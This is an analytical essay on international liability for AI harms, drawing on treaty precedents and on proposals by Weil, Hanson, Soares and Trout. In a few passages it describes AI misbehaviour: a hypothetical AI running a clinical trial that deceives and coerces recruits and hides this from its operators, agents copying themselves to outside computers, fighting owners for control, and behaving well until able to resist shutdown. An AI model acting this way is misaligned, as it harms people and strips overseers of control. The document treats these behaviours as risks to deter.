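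Passengers can sometimes sue in the country where they live, if the airline operates there. A similar rule would help many users of AI. But the convention covers only people with a contract of carriage, and the Kenyan patients are more like people whose house is hit by a falling aircraft. In 2009, governments adopted two further treaties for people on the ground, but neither is known to have taken effect. Airlines wanted one set of rules for their customers, but no group lobbies for people who might be hit by a crashing plane.

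The greatest weakness of nuclear liability law has been that countries can decline to join its conventions. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention. Fallout contaminated farms across Europe, but the Soviet Union paid foreign victims nothing, and no government brought a formal claim. Some governments compensated their own farmers instead.

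The two conventions were also separate, as Tran points out, so membership of one gave a country's victims no rights under the other. A Joint Protocol of 1988, in force since 1992, connects them. If a reactor in a Vienna country contaminates farms in a Paris country, and both have joined the protocol, the operator must compensate the farmers. Many nuclear states still haven't joined the protocol, and China is outside all these treaties.

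The United States joined a different treaty, the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose annex contains a clause letting it keep its own liability system. The treaty also protects American suppliers from some foreign lawsuits. It took effect only in 2015 because it needed members with large nuclear capacity. An AI treaty could likewise accept national systems that gave victims equal protection, and it would probably have to offer American companies something in return for US membership.

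Tran warns that high compulsory minimums, like the €700 million in the Paris system, could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. The problem is smaller if the duty to meet them falls on developers instead of governments. Kenya, for example, could then join without any Kenyan insurer having to cover a frontier model.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol covers damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms that have crossed a border. Each country decides who counts as the operator, which could include the developer, exporter or importer. National authorities must require the operator to limit and repair the damage, and can do the work themselves and recover the cost from the operator. That procedure would suit an AI agent that is still spreading.

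However, the protocol mostly leaves compensation to its members' own laws. Negotiators promised liability rules in 2000 and agreed on them in 2010, and the rules took effect in 2018. More than 50 parties have joined, but the United States has not, and there are no known payments under the protocol.

In 2010, six large biotechnology companies signed a contract, the Compact, that lets states take them to binding arbitration over serious damage to biodiversity. Frontier AI developers could sign a similar contract without waiting for a treaty, although a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive.

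| Treaty | Who pays | Standard of liability | Who joined | Has anyone received money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space, 1972 | The launching state | Strict on Earth, fault in space | About 100 states, including the US, Russia and China | Canada, in a settlement |
| Oil tankers, 1992 | The shipowner and its insurer | Strict, with few exceptions | More than 140 states, but not the US | Yes, often |
| Air travel, 1999 | The airline | Strict up to a limit, then presumed fault | About 140 parties, including the US, China and the EU | Yes, routinely |
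| Nuclear, Paris and Vienna | The reactor's operator | Strict | Many European and some other states, but not the US or China | No major cross-border payment known |
| Modified organisms, 2010 | The operator, as national law defines it | Set by national law | More than 50 parties, but not the US | None known |

### Why many liability treaties never took effect

In 1993 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened a convention that imposed strict liability for a wide range of activities dangerous to the environment, but no country ratified it. A 1999 protocol on damage from hazardous waste needed 20 ratifications and still doesn't have them. A 1996 convention on chemicals carried by sea was still not in force more than 25 years later, partly because many governments didn't report how much cargo each importer received, as the convention required.

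Some of these treaties were so broad that companies and insurers found it hard to estimate what they might owe. Governments also waited for each other, since the first to join would impose costs on its own industry. A country whose courts already served its victims well had little to gain from joining. The first tanker convention, by contrast, covered a single industry, and governments agreed on it within three years of the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, which polluted British and French beaches in 1967.

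The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that advises the UN General Assembly, tried a less demanding approach in 2006. Its principles on the allocation of loss say that states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for people in other countries harmed by hazardous activities. Under the principles, the operator should be liable without proof of fault and should hold insurance. States should ensure that more money is available if this doesn't cover adequate compensation, and foreign victims should have the same access to courts as local ones.

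These principles contain most of what an AI regime needs, but they aren't binding, because the General Assembly only commended them to governments. The commission was also thinking of activities with physical consequences, such as a chemical leak, so a government could argue that the principles don't cover stolen data.

### Four routes to a worldwide rule

A single liability convention could copy the tanker treaty by naming the liable companies, requiring insurance and giving jurisdiction to courts where the harm occurred. The Kenyan patients could then win their case in Nairobi and collect in California. Even if the United States stayed out, they could use the new convention against the Malaysian firm, as long as Malaysia and Kenya had both joined. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident, and the fate of the 1993 convention suggests that negotiators should keep the definition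 narrow.

A framework convention sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas consider this possibly the most workable kind of AI treaty, because states can sign it before they agree on everything. It would also create a regular conference of members, which keeps negotiations going. But states may never agree on the difficult part. Villalobos and Maas mention the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which contained detailed rules on transport but left liability to the 1999 protocol that never took effect.

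One recommendation is a hybrid, in which the first treaty includes firm obligations wherever states already agree. For liability, these could include compulsory insurance, preservation of records and equal access to courts for foreign victims. A later protocol could then settle the amounts. Countries usually can't join a protocol without joining its parent treaty, so a government that objected to the treaty's other rules would also stay out of the compensation scheme.

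Without a treaty, governments could agree on a model statute and pass it separately, much as several countries outside Europe copied the EU's 1985 product liability law. The laws would have to hold the same party liable. If Vietnam makes the deployer liable while an American state makes only the developer liable, a company might have to insure twice for one accident, or a victim might find that each country's law holds the other country's company liable. With matching laws, the patients would still have trouble enforcing a Kenyan judgment abroad.

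A company would need a certificate showing that it holds the insurance required by the two mandates proposed earlier before it could enter a market or use a data centre. A deployer would show its certificate before selling a medical chatbot, and a frontier developer would show one before starting a training run above a set size.

| Route | Who would verify? | Who would judge disputes? | What would happen to non-members? |
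|---|---|---|---|
| Single convention | National regulators, checked by a treaty secretariat | Courts where the harm occurred; arbitration between states | Their companies would need insurance to sell in member states, but their courts need not enforce judgments |
| Framework convention and protocol | National regulators at first, then a body created by the protocol | National courts, or a tribunal if the protocol created one | They would usually be unable to join the protocol alone |
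| Matching national laws | Each country's regulator, with reviews by the others | National courts | Their companies would be liable wherever they did business, if victims could enforce the judgment |
| Certificates for access | Regulators, cloud companies and data centres, using a shared register | National courts for victims; an appeal panel for refused certificates | Their companies would need the same certificate as everyone else |

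The certificate route deals with non-members best because it requires nothing of their governments. But insurance pays nothing unless the company is liable, so the countries issuing certificates would also need matching liability rules. Companies refused entry may also bring legal claims. Turner describes a Chinese company that is claiming up to $8 billion from the Netherlands under an investment treaty, after the Dutch government intervened in its chip business on security grounds. Applying identical rules to domestic and foreign developers would make such claims harder to win.

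Controls on computing power would also depend on a few countries. Most advanced AI chips are American designs made in Taiwan, and American data centres hold a large share of the world's supply. Without American help, other countries could demand certificates only for training on their own territory.

Any treaty would need a rule on when it takes effect. If the rule required members to hold half the world's AI computing capacity between them, early joiners would not have to act alone, but the United States could probably block the treaty by staying out. A threshold based on the size of members' markets would let the EU and a few other large economies start without the United States.

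### What AI treaty proposals say about compensation

The most detailed recent draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI and contains no right to compensation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and create an international agency to monitor chips and inspect suspicious sites. A 15-member council, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would hear disputes between states. Countries in the treaty would normally refuse to sell AI chips to those outside it.

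The draft lets members sabotage or attack facilities that they believe are developing superintelligence. If the council found that an attack had been unnecessary, it could call for sanctions on the attacker, but the data centre's owner would have no right to compensation. This is a surprising gap in a treaty that makes provision for mistakes. Still, the draft's system for tracking chips could support a liability regime, since inspectors who knew where large training runs took place could also check that those runs were insured.

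Other proposals share its emphasis on prevention. Scholefield and colleagues review treaty plans whose lowest computing thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Their headings cover risk thresholds, regulation, types of agreement and five supporting processes, such as auditing and verification, but not compensation. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is already a treaty, but Villalobos and Maas criticise its exceptions for private companies, national security and work done before deployment. The exception for work before deployment matters especially for liability, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing.

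The Internet Governance Forum has come closest to putting liability on the international agenda. In an October 2024 draft, its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence called for a Global AI Liability Task Force to write common principles that countries could adapt. The network also wanted liability rules to incorporate technical standards, and poorer countries to get help enforcing those rules.

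The network suggested borrowing from Australia's law on heavy vehicles, which requires each company in the chain to ensure that the next can meet safety standards. Before supplying the Malaysian firm, the American developer would have to check that it could run a medical chatbot safely. This check works for paying customers, but not for strangers who download a model. The forum is for discussion and can't adopt binding rules. No such task force is known to exist.

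### Government positions in late 2026

The United States remains the main obstacle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump told a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In 2025 he threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A government that demanded insurance certificates from American developers would have to take such threats seriously.

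In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, though the Americans called the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November.

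Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents, but not compensation. Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. An early warning of an incident could still help victims indirectly if it led companies to preserve their records.

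China has done more on liability at home than abroad. On 7 September its Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil liability for harms such as deepfakes, cloned voices and false answers (Mills, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, 2026). The guidance applies existing laws, including the Civil Code. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026), but China isn't known to have proposed an international compensation scheme. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so Beijing would have reason to distrust any treaty that made chip access depend on American approval.

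The EU has the strongest market from which to start a certificate scheme, but it is still debating its own liability rules, as Jahangir reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The EU isn't known to have offered other countries a liability treaty.

Poorer countries have no common position. Vietnam has adopted strict liability for deployers, and in 2024 the Policy Network described a Brazilian bill that would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. The African Union called for accountability in its 2024 strategy but did not create a liability framework. Poorer countries have the most to gain from a worldwide rule, because many of their citizens use foreign models and few of their companies would owe large sums.

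The UN could bring countries together. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, but it didn't give either the task of negotiating a liability treaty. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the industry's own warnings make international legal work urgent. The General Assembly could ask the International Law Commission to adapt its 2006 principles to AI. The United States could vote against that request but not veto it.

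## Can liability deter a loss of control that no one could pay for?

Liability could make developers more careful about disasters that society would survive, if courts made them pay extra for smaller accidents that revealed the larger danger. It would do much less to prevent extinction, so governments would have to control that risk directly by limiting what developers may train or release.

### Damages that come too late

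In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can't promptly stop it. The known cases, such as the break-ins of 2026, did modest damage. But Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If he is right, ordinary damages give developers a reason to prevent only the smaller part of that harm.

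Society would survive a disaster that killed a million people. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the loss would be at least $10 trillion. The developer in the earlier example, with $10 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance, could pay victims about a tenth of a cent for each dollar of loss. It would go bankrupt whether the accident cost $20 billion or $10 trillion.

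Extinction would leave no claimant, court or insurer. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains economists' rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability, which is to divide the harm by the chance that the injurer will have to pay. If courts hold a polluter liable one time in four, they should charge it $40 million for $10 million of damage, so that it pays $10 million on average. The rule fails for extinction because the chance of collecting afterwards is zero, so any charge has to come beforehand.

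### Weil's punitive damages

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would add them when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators. The drug injures 100 people, who lose $100,000 each. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

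The same method works when the accidents are separate. Suppose a project creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, an expected cost of $1 billion. The developer can also expect five smaller accidents with the same underlying cause. If it must pay an extra $200 million for each, it expects to pay an extra $1 billion in all, so it takes the larger danger into account.

Weil's full formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is:

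S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the extra sum for one claimant, and N is the expected cost of the harm that nobody could compensate. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is the total for all claimants. EP measures how closely this accident is connected to the catastrophe, and EA is the average for all accidents. If N is $1 billion and the five accidents cause $10 million of damage each and are equally connected to the catastrophe, S is $1 billion × (10 ÷ 50) × 1, or $200 million.

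Economists call this connection an elasticity. If precautions that halve the harm from an accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. Suppose there are just two accidents, each causing $10 million of damage. In the first, which has an elasticity of 1, an agent copies itself to outside computers. In the second, which has an elasticity of 0.2, a chatbot gives a wrong dose. The first would carry about $833 million and the second about $167 million.

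Weil wants this adjustment because a developer might otherwise concentrate on the accidents that are easiest to prevent. He accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could encourage companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. The formula reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a developer that prevented every small accident would pay no punitive damages.

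### Would small accidents come first?

The extra charge depends heavily on the number of small accidents per catastrophe. The last two ratios in the table are Weil's, applied here to the $10 trillion example.

| Small accidents per catastrophe | Small accidents expected from this project | Extra damages for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | $200 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | $10 billion |
| 10 | 0.001 | $1 trillion |

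The developer with $12 billion could just pay the second amount, but nobody could pay the third. Weil defines CT as expected harm, though he adds that courts could in practice count the harm the system has actually done. If they did, a single accident would make the developer liable for the whole $1 billion. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of one such accident would then expect to pay only $100 million, a tenth of the cost of the risk.

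The 2026 break-ins are some evidence that dangerous systems give early warning. They can't show that every such system will, because a system could behave well until it was able to resist being shut down. Weil sees no strong reason to think warnings unlikely. If such a reason emerged, he would consider licensing AI models the way the United States approves new drugs.

A court can award punitive damages for a warning incident only if someone sues. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI, so no court could add them to compensation for Hugging Face's losses. Public prosecutors or the compensation fund would need the power to claim punitive damages.

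### Who would estimate the risk?

Juries would estimate the risk with help from expert witnesses. Weil suggests that the experts test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Suppose one set of tests finds a 2 per cent chance that a model is capable of causing the $10 trillion disaster, and another finds a 0.5 per cent chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the two gives the 1 in 10,000 chance used in the example. Adding up the expected harm from every route to disaster that the experts examine gives a minimum estimate of the total, since they will miss some routes.

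The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have judged it before training or releasing the model. Weil thinks juries have an advantage over regulators because the accident has shown how the system fails. But under his rule, experts can use the accident to choose which routes to failure to examine, but cannot raise their probability estimates because it happened. That takes away much of the advantage, and jurors who have just heard from the victims may find the rule hard to follow.

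Opposing experts could give enormously different probabilities. If the developer's expert said 1 in 10 million and the victims' expert said 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would be $1 million by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and suspects that developers would find strong legal teams a more reliable investment than safety.

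Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of how large that risk is. That is true, but some policies can use a rougher estimate. A regulator that refused any project with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would refuse this project whether the true figure was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but the damages would differ tenfold between those two figures.

### Legal limits on the awards

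American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and victims of an AI accident could rarely prove either. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The constitutional guarantee of due process would still restrict awards far out of proportion to the harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages would be 20 times the compensation in the example of five accidents, and 200 times in Weil's clinical trial.

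He has some support. In 1993 the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. This second ruling is a serious obstacle, because nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside any particular case.

A worldwide regime would also have difficulty using punitive damages. Many countries don't award them, and in 1992 Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. Unless the law changed, a developer's compulsory policy might pay nothing towards the extra $200 million.

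### Hanson's formula and McCluskey's scenarios

Robin Hanson's proposal avoids having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In *foom liability*, he sets the damages at D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to victims, while M and F are numbers that legislators would choose. N, which has a different meaning here from Weil's N, counts how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
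- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3 and the victims lose $2 million. If none of the conditions is met, the developer owes $12 million. If four are met it owes $972 million, and if all eight are met it owes about $79 billion. Lawyers would fight over each condition, because persuading the court to drop one of four would save the developer $648 million.

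Hanson would require developers to insure. Their insurers would have to predict how often such accidents happen and how many conditions each would meet. That is difficult, but it doesn't involve pricing extinction. He assumes that near misses are much more common than catastrophes and that precautions against near misses also prevent catastrophes. Hanson is less worried than many people about an imminent AI disaster, and wants a policy that costs little if the danger turns out to be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more worried, said that if governments enforced this regime worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

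In his June 2023 reply, also called *foom liability*, Peter McCluskey imagines what would happen if governments agreed internationally on strict liability and compulsory insurance for such accidents. He gives the following probabilities, which he describes as vague intuitions.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell cover, and expected damages keep rising |
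| Leaky ban | 55% | Laboratories postpone large training runs, while start-ups find ways round the rules |
| Useful delay | 10% | Premiums fall from over $10 billion to $3 billion in about 18 months, and safety research increases |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies pay perhaps $10 billion each, and insurers teach them little |
| Little effect | 20% | Companies insure themselves or accept the cost, and continue |

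McCluskey gives the insurance requirement only a 5 per cent chance of producing an important safety benefit, but still prefers it to any pause or ban he considers likely. He guesses that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive. His main concern is a laboratory that is overconfident about safety but would still respond to the cost of medium-sized accidents, so he needs insurers to price those accidents, not extinction. He also worries that some countries would tolerate insurers that could never pay.

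His premiums are plausible. At the rates insurers quoted to Trout, $50 billion of cover would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year. But no company can buy that much cover. Allen describes how Iran's oil exports fell sharply when tankers carrying its oil lost the insurance they needed to dock at most major terminals. A strict AI mandate could likewise become a ban if nobody sold the cover. Today's market suggests that the chance of this is higher than McCluskey's 5 per cent, unless governments supplied the cover themselves.

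### Paying for the risk in advance

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a developer should pay everyone whose life it endangers before it takes the risk. An ordinary insurance policy against extinction would be almost free, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Soares offers advance payment as a principle, but doubts that governments could run such a scheme. In practice, he wants them to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development.

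Soares assumes that someone could estimate the probability, perhaps through large prediction markets. A reader commenting on *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* calculated what the industry would owe. The reader took a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100, a figure from people with strong forecasting records who took part in a forecasting tournament, and valued the world at 20 times its annual output. Spread over 77 years, the bill came to about $100 billion a year. AI specialists in the same tournament put the risk at about 3 per cent, which would raise the bill to nearly $800 billion a year.

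Other readers objected that nobody has the data to calculate the probability, and that officials could use the power to charge for imagined harm against any activity they disliked. One said that if he were rich, no payment would persuade him to accept a 16 per cent chance of death. These are strong objections to setting an exact price for extinction, but weaker objections to charging something, since a price of zero is also an estimate and probably a worse one.

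Financial markets wouldn't solve the problem either. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risks. The bonds' prices could help estimate the risk of survivable disasters. But investors wouldn't demand extra interest for the chance of extinction, because they would have no use for the money afterwards.

Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run. For the project in the example, the fee would be $1 billion, whether or not an accident followed. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents more when their answer proved more common than the group had predicted. Under certain conditions, this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, makes honest answers earn the most. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating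 that developer's fee, which would remove the developer's reason to understate the danger.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Under the matching formula Trout suggests, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore rewards research that several developers find useful.

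Trout's fee is better suited to extinction than damages are, because it doesn't depend on warnings or lawsuits. But the survey rewards unexpected agreement rather than accuracy, and experts can share a mistake about something that has never happened. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to cover harm over which nobody would sue, and extinction is clearly such a harm.

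### Liability or rules in advance

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability and regulation by who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each approach costs to run. The table applies these tests to frontier AI.

| Test | Ordinary accident | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction |
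|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Usually the developer | The developer knows its model, but regulators may see dangers across the industry | Nobody knows much |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Only a small part | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Sometimes, if the loss is worth a lawsuit | Probably, if they can trace the AI | No |
| Which costs less to run? | Usually liability, which costs money only after harm | Unclear | Regulation, since liability can't operate |

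A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), shows how the second and third tests interact. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h, where x is the firm's spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. A firm facing liability instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the harm is $10 trillion, the firm has $12 billion to lose and the chance of a lawsuit is one half, the firm acts as though the harm were $6 billion, which is 0.06 per cent of the actual harm.

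Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little. Combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the regulator can set a lower standard and let the threat of damages push the more dangerous firms beyond it. But if q or y is low enough, no firm goes beyond the standard and liability adds nothing.

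The model therefore supports a large role for liability in ordinary accidents, a combination of liability and regulation for many larger ones, and regulation alone for extinction. The case for regulation is even stronger if developers underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

Weil would rely mainly on liability even for catastrophic risks, because it makes developers bear the cost of the dangers they create. He argues that the pressure on developers also rises with the danger, whereas an agency has to keep updating its rules for a technology that developers understand better than it does. He accepts that lawsuits may establish the liability rules too slowly, so he wants legislators to settle them early and let developers respond to the prospect of paying. He was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as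 a way to fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation.

Weil is more convincing about everyday precautions than about extinction. He says that no rules short of a global ban above some level of capability could make arbitrarily capable AI safe. That is a good reason not to rely on a safety checklist, but it also supports the ban, or a licence that a regulator can refuse if a developer can't show that its next model is safe.

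### How developers might respond

Larger penalties give developers a stronger reason to hide accidents, which outsiders might not discover on their own. Australian officials, for example, might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't told them. Suppose reporting an accident costs $200 million in punitive damages, and outsiders would discover a hidden one only 20 per cent of the time. If the penalty were the same, hiding it would cost $40 million on average. By Shavell's rule, the penalty for a hidden accident would have to be $1 billion for hiding it to cost as much as reporting it. Rewards for whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery, and a discount for prompt reporting would reduce the cost of coming forward.

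A developer could also move its riskiest work into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had only $50 million, the $200 million penalty would deter it no more than a $50 million penalty would. Shavell lists four possible remedies: liability for whoever has some control over the company that can't pay, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability. The first two would help with the $200 million penalty, but no asset requirement could cover a $10 trillion loss.

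Competition may weaken the threat of liability even for a rich company. Trout describes frontier AI as an existential race for market share, which distorts how companies divide their research spending. Suppose a developer might owe $1 billion in six years but thinks it has only an even chance of surviving that long. If it also discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, it would value that debt at about $280 million today. A delay that made its model safer but cost it $500 million in sales would then seem too expensive.

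A premium or fee due before training can't be discounted in this way. Weil's framework includes one. In a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February, he combined punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Neither measure would much influence a government's own AI project, because officials respond more to political pressure than to costs that taxpayers bear.
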